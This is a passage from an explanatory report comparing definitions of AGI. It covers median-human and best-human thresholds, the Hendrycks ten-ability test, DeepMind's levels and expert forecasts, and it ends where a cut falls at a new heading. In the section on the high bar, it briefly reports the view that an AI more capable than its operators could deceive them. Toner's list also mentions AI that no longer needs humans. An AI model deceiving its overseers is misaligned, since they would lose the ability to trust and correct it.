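Related skills help a little. A bookkeeper who could also do half the work in five neighbouring occupations at the level of the median professional would cover about 8% of economically valuable tasks. To reach one half, the bookkeeper would need to match the median professional across the equivalent of 22 occupations. Even at only three years each, learning them would take 66 years.

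This conclusion holds strongly for a modern economy, but it depends on how tasks are weighted. In a country where farming took up 60% of all working hours, a farmer who matched the median farmer on five sixths of farm work would reach the required half if tasks were weighted by hours. When most people in England worked on farms, many ordinary people might have come close to passing. That would have been because the economy was less varied, not because they were more intelligent than people today.

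### Passing after training

If the bar is the trained-newcomer median, the share of people who pass depends on when they take the tests. Suppose a randomly chosen adult trains for a month in one task, takes the test, and then moves on to the next. On each test the person is a typical trained newcomer and has a one-half chance of reaching the median. The calculation is then the same as for the whole population, and about half of people pass if abilities are symmetrically distributed.

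If the person has to be able to do all of the tasks at once, training time is a serious obstacle. At the confident commenter's proposed three weeks each, learning half of O*NET's roughly 920 occupations would take more than 26 years without holidays. At a month each, it would take 38. The person would have forgotten many of the first occupations long before learning the last. Weighting occupations by the number of people who work in them would shorten the training, because the person could concentrate on the largest.

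Almost everyone fails without training, because a person who has never done most of the work on the list can't match people with a month of practice, except at tasks that need little skill or resemble work the person already does.

In the professor's account, the person gets time to learn but must then be able to replace a worker. Whether the average adult could do this for half of all jobs is an open question. It depends on aptitude as well as time, because there may be jobs in which an average person could never match the median professional, even with unlimited training.

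Suppose the average adult could reach the practitioner median within three months in jobs that employ 40% of workers, and within three years in jobs that employ another 30%, but could never reach it in the rest. The professor's claim would then be false if "a finite training period" meant three months and true if it meant three years. If each occupation counted equally, the claim might be false in both cases, because the jobs that are quickest to learn tend to employ the most people. Researchers could measure these percentages in principle, but only by training ordinary adults in many unrelated trades.

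### What follows if few people pass

If the practitioner median is the right standard, almost nobody passes. One conclusion, drawn in the LessWrong post, is that the bar is too high for anything called "human-level". An AI that could do everything a particular competent adult can do, including learning a new trade at normal human speed, would fail, although most people would consider it a clear case of AGI.

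It is less obvious how far to lower the bar. One commenter pointed out that apes, dolphins and dogs are also generally intelligent, and that none of the definitions the post discusses includes them. A newborn baby would fail any test of economically valuable work. Another commenter noted that people start life with very little intelligence and gain it as they grow, and concluded that a test should measure the ability to learn instead of knowledge or skill.

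A very low bar also lets in systems that few people would call general. One of the easiest tests on the post's list requires a system to match an average human on at least two tests designed for humans, provided those tests were not in its training data. Nearly every adult could do this on some pair of tests, but so could a program that did only arithmetic and spelling. A test that includes more general intelligences is likely to include more narrow systems too, unless it measures something other than the number of tasks a system can do.

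A second conclusion is that the threshold is a reasonable way to compare a system with a varied workforce, but not with an individual. No individual can do half of the work in an economy, but 22 well-chosen specialists could pass the test with 44 occupations, and many small companies employ that many people. Someone who accepts this could keep using the threshold to follow the effects of AI on employment, but stop calling it a definition of human-level intelligence.

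Supporters can also say that human failure doesn't undermine the definition, because people fail for reasons that don't apply to software. People run out of time, learn one thing at a time, forget, and can't pass on a skill without teaching it. A company can train a system on many kinds of work at once and then copy it as often as it likes. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, similarly says that no one can easily combine the abilities of all humans in one person, but that this is possible for AI, at least in theory.

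This is a good reason not to expect human and machine pass rates to be alike, but it does not show that the threshold measures general intelligence. If we call people general despite their failing, we are giving them credit for what they could learn, whereas a machine gets credit under the threshold only for what it can already do. A machine that could learn any job in a month, but had not yet learned any, would be at least as general as a person by the first standard and would score zero by the second. Testing the machine after training would treat both alike and bring the threshold closer to the professor's original idea.

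### A test for one well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors, tries to set a standard that one person could meet. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers abilities that such adults often have and deliberately excludes their combined knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

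The definition in "A Definition of AGI" is not meant to predict automation. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. It also rejects profit as a sign of AGI, since a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many mental tests and studying which results were correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten abilities worth 10 points each and defined an AGI as a system that scores all 100. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

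| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
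| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Imagining a folded or rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores are for old systems, and the *A Definition of AGI* website gives no scores for later models. They are therefore more useful for seeing how the test works than for judging current AI.

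Well-educated adults might not get all 100 points. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the use of a particular pose in Greek sculpture, and a calculus problem. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, which is more than having a degree.

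The difficulty is the same one that eliminated Daniels's airmen. If the bar for each ability were the median among graduates, only about 4% of graduates would reach it on all ten in the statistical model with r = 0.3. If the bar were low enough for 90% of graduates to clear it on each ability, about half would clear all ten. A test that requires success at everything can therefore exclude many of the people it is meant to describe, even when each part is fairly easy for them. Such a test would still exclude far fewer people than the practitioner version of the median-half threshold.

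#### Weak abilities and averages

Several critics object to adding the ten scores together. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the test a flat checklist. A system that scored 90% on speed and nothing on storing memories would get 9 points towards AGI from these two abilities. He doubts that a system that can't retain anything new between sessions could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues raise much the same problem themselves. They say a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing each ability's score along with the total.

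Fourati proposes a different way to combine them. If a system's scores on n abilities are s₁ to sₙ, its generalised mean is

> Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. As p falls, the weakest abilities matter more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any ability is. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, one point above the published total.)

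Part of the drop from GPT-5's ordinary average to its geometric mean depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth and gets 16%. Replacing them with one thousandth would roughly double that result, although both replacements represent practically no ability. Whichever is used, any measure that penalises weak abilities will still give GPT-5 a score well below its ordinary average.

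The criticism affects partial scores much more than it affects whether a system counts as AGI. A system needs all 100 points to count, so one without memory storage can't qualify, however good it is at everything else. Under the median-half threshold, a system can qualify despite its weaknesses if it does well enough on other tasks.

Fourati's approach would not fix the threshold, however, because nearly every human would score close to zero if it were applied to a list of occupations. A good accountant usually has no ability in surgery or roofing. Requiring balance is reasonable for memory, reasoning and perception, which almost everyone has to some degree, but much less so for trades, in which people deliberately specialise.

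#### Tools and unusual minds

Another complaint is that the test would exclude some genuine AGIs. It does not let a system use external tools to make up for missing memory, so GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and give the examples of searching a database instead of remembering and keeping a huge amount of text in working memory instead of learning from it. They say these methods are inefficient and hide weaknesses that will matter in tasks lasting days or weeks.

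The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* asks why a model may then reason step by step in writing, since this also uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. The post argues that the rule assumes a mind must be a single self-contained unit, like a person's. Its counterexample is the tines, a species in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. One tine is about as intelligent as a wolf, but a pack of four or five that exchange thoughts by sound forms a single mind as intelligent as a human. An artificial mind made of separable parts might fail a test that required switching some of them off.

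Like the objection to the median-half threshold, this one is that a definition excludes minds that are obviously general. But the threshold handles the tines better, because it measures only the quality of the work. A system can keep its memories in a database, on paper or in another part of the pack, and an employer probably wouldn't care which, as long as the work was good.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a smaller gap. It praises the ten abilities because psychologists chose them before anyone tested an AI on them, so nobody can narrow the list to suit a particular system. But it points out that the definition doesn't state whether a system may rely on someone to prompt it for each answer. A well-educated adult can usually notice what needs doing without being asked. Much paid work depends on this skill, and a system could get full marks for answering questions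 without demonstrating it.

### Whether humans are general at all

Goldfeder and colleagues reject *A Definition of AGI* because it takes humans as the model of generality, which they think makes it unnecessarily narrow. Yampolskiy uses the same idea to argue that humans are not AGI-level intelligences. If he is right, a definition of AGI should exclude humans.

Yampolskiy opens by imagining a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that most people can't do these things, so its human-level AI can't either. Few customers would be satisfied with that explanation. Yampolskiy argues that people expect much more of AGI than of a human, although they use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably.

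His argument has three steps:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.
2. There are things that machines can learn but no unaided human can.
3. Humans are therefore not general.

For the second step, he lists things that narrow programs could already do in 2020, such as working out a password from the sound of typing, or a person's age and sex from an image of the retina. He also uses LeCun's thought experiment about the nerve fibres, about a million per eye, that connect the eyes to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a fixed but random order, LeCun says, the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if this were done in infancy. All the information would still reach the brain, but the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

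Yampolskiy suggests showing that a task is beyond people by estimating how long an average person would need to learn it. If that is more than 120 years, a generous limit for a human life, no one can learn it. If this test were applied to the whole list in the median-half threshold, learning half of all occupations to a professional standard would also count as impossible, although people can learn each of them separately.

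The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on its first step. Hardly anyone who calls people generally intelligent means that they can learn everything any possible agent could. By Yampolskiy's definition, a machine that could learn every job, science and art would not be general if some other machine could learn one thing it could not. He accepts a similarly strong conclusion, that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

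He also claims that this settles the debate about how quickly AI will go from matching an ordinary person to exceeding everyone at everything, in favour of a very fast transition. But it only changes which of those two points people call AGI. If AI reaches the second point ten years after the first, the transition still takes ten years.

Another of his claims shows how much the result depends on the list of problems. He suggests that a single agent combining the narrow programs of 2020 would on average have outperformed any person across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. This may be true, because people never face most possible problems and can't solve them. But nobody pays for solutions to most of these problems, so they would have almost no weight in the median-half threshold, and the same agent would have failed it.

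Yampolskiy's separate term for human-level AI is still useful here. A system that passed the practitioner version of the threshold would have a far wider range of skills than any person, so "human-level" describes it badly. It would also fall well short of what he calls AGI, because it could pass without being able to learn anything that people can't.

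## How it compares with definitions that require the best human level at everything

A system could match the median human on half of economically valuable tasks without being the best in the world at anything. Other definitions of advanced AI compare the system with much more skilled people, require success on a much larger share of tasks, or do both.

### Four strong definitions

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029. He has kept to that date since, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). People usually describe his standard as the ability to do any intellectual task that a human can do. If "a human" means a typical person, a machine could meet this standard without being outstanding at anything. If it means anyone at all, the machine must match the best human at every task, even those only one person in the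 world can do.

The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, says "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the answers of 352 researchers, uses the same definition. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore advantages that come from being human, such as being accepted on a jury. The definition requires machines to outperform human workers at 100% of tasks, including physical work. But it doesn't specify a percentile of human workers, so a machine slightly better than the median worker at everything might qualify if it was also cheaper.

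The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025, defines a "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) as one that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the clearest best-human definition of the four because it states both the human level and the share of tasks. However, a reader commenting on one of the project's posts objected that "virtually" has no exact meaning. A system that fell short on 1% of tasks would probably qualify, but it is hard to say whether one that fell short on 5% would.

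The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, uses numbers instead. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
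- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Requiring 90% of tasks "in every occupation" is stricter than requiring 90% of all tasks. Suppose there are 100 office occupations of equal size, and a system beats the 90th-percentile professional on 95% of the tasks in 99 of them and on 80% in the last. The system succeeds on nearly 95% of all tasks, but it fails the definition because it falls below 90% in one occupation.

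A footnote in the same post describes the standard differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In an occupation with a million workers, 100,000 are at or above the 90th percentile. A system at the 92nd percentile on everything would therefore meet the main definition but fall far short of the footnote's.

### Percentile and share on one grid

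Definitions that use the same reference population and weighted task list can differ only in the human percentile an AI must match and the share of tasks on which it must do so. The median-half definition requires the 50th percentile on 50% of tasks, while best-human definitions require a percentile near 100 on nearly 100% of tasks.

Google DeepMind researchers published a grid of this kind in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It has six performance levels, each with a narrow and a general version.

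| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
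| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | The protein-folding system AlphaFold |

A general system at level 2 is a "Competent AGI", and one at level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and some later papers still use that name.

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. For writing in English, they are everyone who is literate and fluent in English. They form a fourth reference population, whose median lies between the whole-population median and the practitioner median. For surgery, skilled adults are almost all surgeons, but for chess they include every casual player who knows the rules, so their median is far below that of professionals.

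The grid is much less exact about the share of tasks. Morris and colleagues say that a Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks". Later they decline to set a percentage, but expect it to be very high, though probably not 100%. A very high percentage is a lot more than "most" usually means. If "most" means just over half, Competent AGI is nearly the same as the median-half threshold for cognitive work, but it is much harder to reach if "most" means 90% or more.

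There is also a large gap between the narrow and general columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that this treats generality as binary. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose graded levels based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how diverse those tasks are. A share of tasks serves roughly the same purpose, though it measures only quantity. Morris and colleagues also require general systems to be able to learn new skills and determine when to ask for help, which neither axis covers.

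Morris and colleagues think the phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter best matches Exceptional AGI, which they set at the 99th percentile. The median-half definition uses similar wording but sets the threshold at the 50th percentile.

Some definitions require only an ordinary human level, but across all or almost all tasks or abilities. In a survey of the public's views on AI, GovAI asked when machines would reach *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning they could perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each one. *A Definition of AGI* requires every ability on its list, but only at the level of a well-educated adult.

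| Definition | Human level | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median-half threshold | Median | Half of economically valuable tasks |
| GovAI | Median | Almost all economically relevant tasks |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Median of skilled adults | "Most" cognitive tasks, or a very high percentage |
| FRI | 90th percentile of professionals | 90% of non-physical tasks in every office occupation |
| DeepMind's Exceptional AGI | 99th percentile of skilled adults | As for Competent AGI |
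| TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Kurzweil, if "a human" means anyone | The best human | All intellectual tasks |
| AI Impacts | "Human workers", with no percentile | All tasks, including physical ones |

AI Impacts and GovAI both use Müller and Bostrom's term "high-level machine intelligence", but with these stricter definitions.

### Two invented systems

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, unrelated to those in the earlier ten-job economy, show what the grid distinguishes. A is at the 99.9th percentile of practitioners on 60% of tasks and at the 10th percentile on the other 40%. B is at the 55th percentile on every task. The example assumes that every occupation has the same mix of A's strong and weak tasks, and that practitioners count as DeepMind's "skilled adults".

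| Definition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Median on half the tasks | Passes, with 60% | Passes, with 100% |
| Median on every task | Fails | Passes |
| DeepMind's levels, if "most" means over half | Exceptional AGI | Competent AGI |
| DeepMind's levels, if "most" means at least 90% | Emerging AGI | Competent AGI |
| FRI | Fails, with 60% in each occupation | Fails, with 0% |
| TED-AI | Fails | Fails |

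A and B both meet the median-half threshold, although their abilities are very different. A is outstanding at more than half of all work and nearly incompetent at the rest, while B is slightly better than the average worker in every trade. A company that needed someone to take over a job from start to finish would prefer B, but one that could leave people the 40% of work that A does badly would gain far more from A.

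DeepMind's levels place A and B at different levels, but A's level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". A is two levels above B if the share is just over half, and one level below B if it is 90%.

Neither system meets the best-human standard. B is good at every task but doesn't match the best human at any of them. A fails mainly because of the 40% of tasks it does poorly, but it may also fall short on the tasks it does well. If a million people do a job, 1,000 of them are at least as good as a system at the 99.9th percentile, and a strict best-human definition requires the system to match the best of them.

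Burnell and colleagues describe similar profiles for their ten mental faculties. They expect a system below the human median on one or more faculties to struggle in at least some real-world situations, and a system above the median on all ten to do well in many of them. Their top profile is at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample instead, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

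Best-human definitions are harder to meet than a median-human definition, and also harder to test, except in fields such as chess, where the best people are already known. A random sample of 100 practitioners would locate the median to within about 10 percentile points, but there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it would include no one from the top 1%. To have a 95% chance of including even one person from the top 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 practitioners.

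### Why a system without weaknesses would be far above people

System B resembles what many people imagine when they hear "human-level AI", but developers are unlikely to build anything like it because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others.

A simple model makes this more exact. Let d(t) be the system's ability at task t minus the human median, measured in standard deviations of human ability. Suppose that across a long list of tasks d(t) is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of tasks on which the system is at or above the human median is then Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function as before. To reach a share s, the system needs

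> μ = σ · Φ⁻¹(s)

If σ is 1, meaning that the system's abilities vary across tasks as much as people vary on a single task, the system needs the following averages.

| Share of tasks at or above the median | Average lead over the median human, in standard deviations | Percentile on a typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50th |
| 90% | 1.3 | 90th |
| 99% | 2.3 | 99th |
| Every one of 1,000 tasks | About 3.2 | 99.9th |

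The last row uses the fact that the lowest of 1,000 normally distributed numbers is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean. When the system matches the median human on its worst task, it would be above about the 99.9th percentile on half of its tasks and better than anyone alive on its strongest.

The result depends on σ, which measures how much the system's abilities vary. If σ is half as large, the system's typical task is at about the 95th percentile when the last weakness disappears. If σ is twice as large, its typical task is 6.5 standard deviations above the median, which is beyond any human. B's profile requires σ to be zero. Developers can reduce σ by working on their systems' weakest tasks, and customer complaints give them a commercial reason to do so. But they also have a reason to keep improving what sells, which is often what the system already does well.

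Requiring the best human level on every task is stricter still. If abilities are normally distributed, the best of a million people is about 4.9 standard deviations above the median, so with σ at 1 the system's average lead over the median would have to be about 8.1 standard deviations. The exact figure is unreliable, because nobody knows whether the normal distribution holds that far from the median. But it suggests that a system meeting a best-human definition would be far better than the best people at most tasks.

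"The best human at each task", like the median human, is not an actual person. In the earlier table of a cook, an accountant and a welder, the best score in each trade is 9, but nobody has a 9 in more than one. A best-human definition compares one system with a different person for each task. With 1,000 tasks, this could mean 1,000 people, each of whom spent years on one speciality while the others did everything else. Calling this standard "human-level" is misleading, because it compares the system with humanity's combined talent rather than any one person's.

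### How far the median is from the best

The choice between a median-human and a best-human standard would matter little if the two levels were close together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who both write about the dangers of AI, have pictured intelligence as a line on which a village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, with a chimpanzee much further back. On this picture, an AI that reached the median human level would pass the best humans soon afterwards.

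Critics reply that in many fields, such as mathematics, programming, fiction and strategy games, the median practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The history of game-playing programs gives them some support, since years or decades passed between the first programs that could beat weak players at draughts, chess or Go and the first that could beat everyone. People who expect a fast transition can also find support in this history, because a few decades is very short compared with the time humans took to evolve.

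Chess ratings show how far the best player is from a typical one. A typical tournament player has a rating of around 1,500, and Magnus Carlsen's is around 2,840. The rating formula predicts that the typical player would score one point in about 2,200 games against him. The gap seems smaller in research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the top researcher at a leading AI company gets about four times as much value from each experiment they choose as the median researcher does. Their central estimates, which are informed guesses, range from 4 to 4.35.

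These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. People whose brains differ very little can produce work of very different value, especially in winner-take-all fields. For example, the village idiot and Einstein may have similar brains despite the large difference in their ability at physics.

The AI Futures Project also defines superintelligence in terms of this distance. In its model, a superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition, too, depends on which humans are used for the median. If the median chess professional has a rating of 2,400, a superintelligence at chess needs a rating of about 3,720. The best chess programs are already close, at roughly 3,700, although their ratings come from games against other programs and are only loosely comparable with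 human ratings. If the median were that of tournament players in general, the required rating would be about 5,500, far above that of any program.

### Copies of a median worker

A program at the 55th percentile can do the work of thousands of people, because its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows, often much faster than a person works. The median-half threshold measures only the quality of the work, not its speed or quantity, so one slow copy and a million fast ones score the same.

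Quantity can sometimes replace quality. Suppose the median worker has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem, the attempts are independent, and anyone can recognise a correct answer. With 500 attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is

> 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

For problems like this, a large group of median copies could perform like an expert. More copies don't help if the worker has no chance of success, and they help little if no one can tell which of the 500 answers is right. Copies of the same program also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than those of 500 people.

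Research is a mixed case because AI experiments need computing power, and a thousand median researchers sharing the same machines can't run a thousand times as many experiments as one. If the top researcher gets four times as much value from each experiment, the median researchers need four times the computing power to keep up. The AI Futures Project therefore models skill at choosing experiments separately from coding, and expects improvements in coding to matter less as computing power becomes the bottleneck.

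Some definitions specify speed and number of copies. The project's earlier "superhuman coder" had to be as productive as an AI company with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the original staff's labour, before counting the increase in skill. The project's more recent "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. An AI could meet that test with a few copies doing excellent work or very many doing adequate work.

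The definitions set different limits on cost, which affects how many copies of a system anyone can afford. A system that did every task perfectly at twice the cost of human labour would meet FRI's limit but fail AI Impacts' definition, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

### What supports the high bar

The LessWrong post argued for a definition of AGI that most humans would meet. One objection was that such a definition misses what matters, because humanity's power comes from what a small minority can do. Most people could not have devised general relativity or contributed usefully to an unsolved problem in mathematics, even with training. An AI that matched the median human at everything would add a great deal of labour, but perhaps no discoveries of that kind.

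Much of the literature on AI danger is also about systems more capable than the median human. Morris and colleagues assign risks to each level of their grid. They think most risks at the lower levels come from what people do with AI, and they expect many concerns about extreme or existential risk to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. For instance, an AI that is better than its operators at a wide range of tasks could deceive them. The AI Futures Project's model has a separate milestone for an AI with the research judgement of the best human researcher, because that is when AI could replace all human researchers in developing better AI.

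This is a good argument for a high percentile, but a much weaker one for a high share of tasks. System A could be among the most skilled hackers in the world and still fail every best-human definition because it was bad at bookkeeping. Morris and colleagues similarly say that a system might be dangerous if it acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. People who want a warning of danger should therefore watch particular skills, because a system could become dangerous before it meets a definition that covers every task.

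Ordinary work also matters more than the retort implies. Most of the economy consists of tasks that people of ordinary ability do after some training, and a cheap machine that did half of them would change employment even if it never discovered anything. Morris and colleagues think that even Competent AGI, their level for 50th-percentile performance, might bring rapid social change.

### What counts against it

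FRI's survey of April and May 2026 gives some support to the LessWrong post's complaint that a very high bar makes AGI seem distant. FRI asked experts how important AI would be in 2040, using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by how much they change society. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. They gave a 24% chance to a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and 11% to the level above that. In total, they gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity by 2040.

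The same panel was much more cautious about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would exist by 2039. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Combining averages and medians is imprecise, and the two questions covered slightly different dates, but these problems alone don't explain the gap between 70% and 20%. The AGI forecast alone therefore gives a poor idea of what the experts expect by 2040.

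A second objection is that very strong AI already has a name. In DeepMind's grid, "artificial superintelligence" means a system that outperforms all humans over a wide range of tasks, which is only slightly more than a strict best-human definition of AGI requires. If AGI means nearly the same thing, there is no common term for a system like B, which could take over almost any job without being exceptional at anything.

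Under the AI Futures Project's definitions, a TED-AI can be less capable than a superintelligence, since it only has to match the top experts. But if a TED-AI could produce a superintelligence within months, having separate terms for them would matter little to anyone except modellers.

### How the wording changes the forecasts

In 2026, forecasts for advanced AI range from the late 2020s to the next century. Part of this range comes from the questions.

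| Question | Who answered, and when | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that a company would keep in preference to all its programmers | Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| The same | Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| FRI's definition of AGI | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The same | Experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
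| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The first two forecasts are from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which brought its dates forward by more than a year in three months, and its date for a TED-AI by about a year and a half. The August update shortened the timelines slightly again. In it, a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder needs only one set of skills, so it should arrive no later than a TED-AI. Both forecasts are compatible with AI reaching the best human level at everything much later.

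The forecasts also differ in their assumptions. The AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. FRI asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, and an AI that met the technical conditions would not count unless it was on sale. FRI's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Once that 80% is included, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, based on a straight line between the published percentiles.

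AI Impacts' surveys show how much wording alone can change forecasts. Besides the question about every task, AI Impacts asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the forecast date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Instead, it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and about a century later in the 2022 survey, where the date for every task was around 2060.

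Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, attribute the later date, 2116, to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of this report for the research organisation RAND, and its human authors checked and revised it.) But the question, as printed by AI Impacts (2022), was when "machines could be built" to do each occupation, which concerns capability alone. Respondents may still have imagined deployment, because "full automation of labor" suggests a world in which nobody works. Or they may have thought of a few easily described tasks in the first question and of whole careers in the second. Either way, 2047 and 2116 cannot both be careful estimates, by the same group, of when the technology will be possible.

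Sarma and colleagues report that even with the same definition, changing the form of the question can move the forecast date by ten to fifteen years. Forecasters can be asked for the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year, or for the year that corresponds to a given probability.

Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement, however. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the definition used by the forecasting website Metaculus too strict because it includes robotics, which is lagging behind, and too loose because it requires neither long independent projects nor new scientific insights. In 2022, 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, a much later forecast than Metaculus's own users gave. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach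 very different conclusions.

### Whether one word is still useful

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that "AGI" is no longer a useful term. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it would have met all the definitions at roughly the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered. Because its abilities are so uneven, years may pass between when it meets the first definition and when it meets the last. The model with 1,000 tasks gives the same result. When σ is close to zero, a system reaches the median on half its tasks and on all of them at almost the same time, and the gap between the two dates widens as σ grows.

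Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which you can point to from far away to show someone a direction, but not once you are inside it. In the early 2000s, the term helped distinguish general systems from programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. She thinks it had stopped being useful by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but in most ways not at human level. Since then, serious people have announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others have said it is at least a decade away.

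She suggests replacing it according to what the speaker wants to say. People who expect a sudden change should name the milestone that would cause it and explain why. Her examples include:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could set off very rapid improvement;
- AI that is as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent mass unemployment;
- AI that can maintain its own energy and chip supply, and so would no longer need humans.

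People who only mean that AI still has a long way to go can say so, or use "superintelligence", which Toner thinks is still far enough away to serve as a direction. One of her readers doubts that this will last, having already seen misleading definitions of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's experience gives some support to both Toner and the reader. In December 2025 the project wrote that it had more or less abandoned "AGI" for exact terms such as TED-AI, but in 2026 it labelled its charts "AGI" again, with a note that it meant TED-AI.

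Toner's criticism of the term "AGI" applies equally to the median-half threshold and the best-human definitions. One can accept it and still use either as a measurement, provided that people state the percentile, the share of tasks and the reference population. She also quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that different people interpret them in very different ways. "Economically valuable tasks" has the same problem. Toner recommends that people who expect AI to transform the world make concrete predictions instead, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

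## Whether current systems meet the threshold

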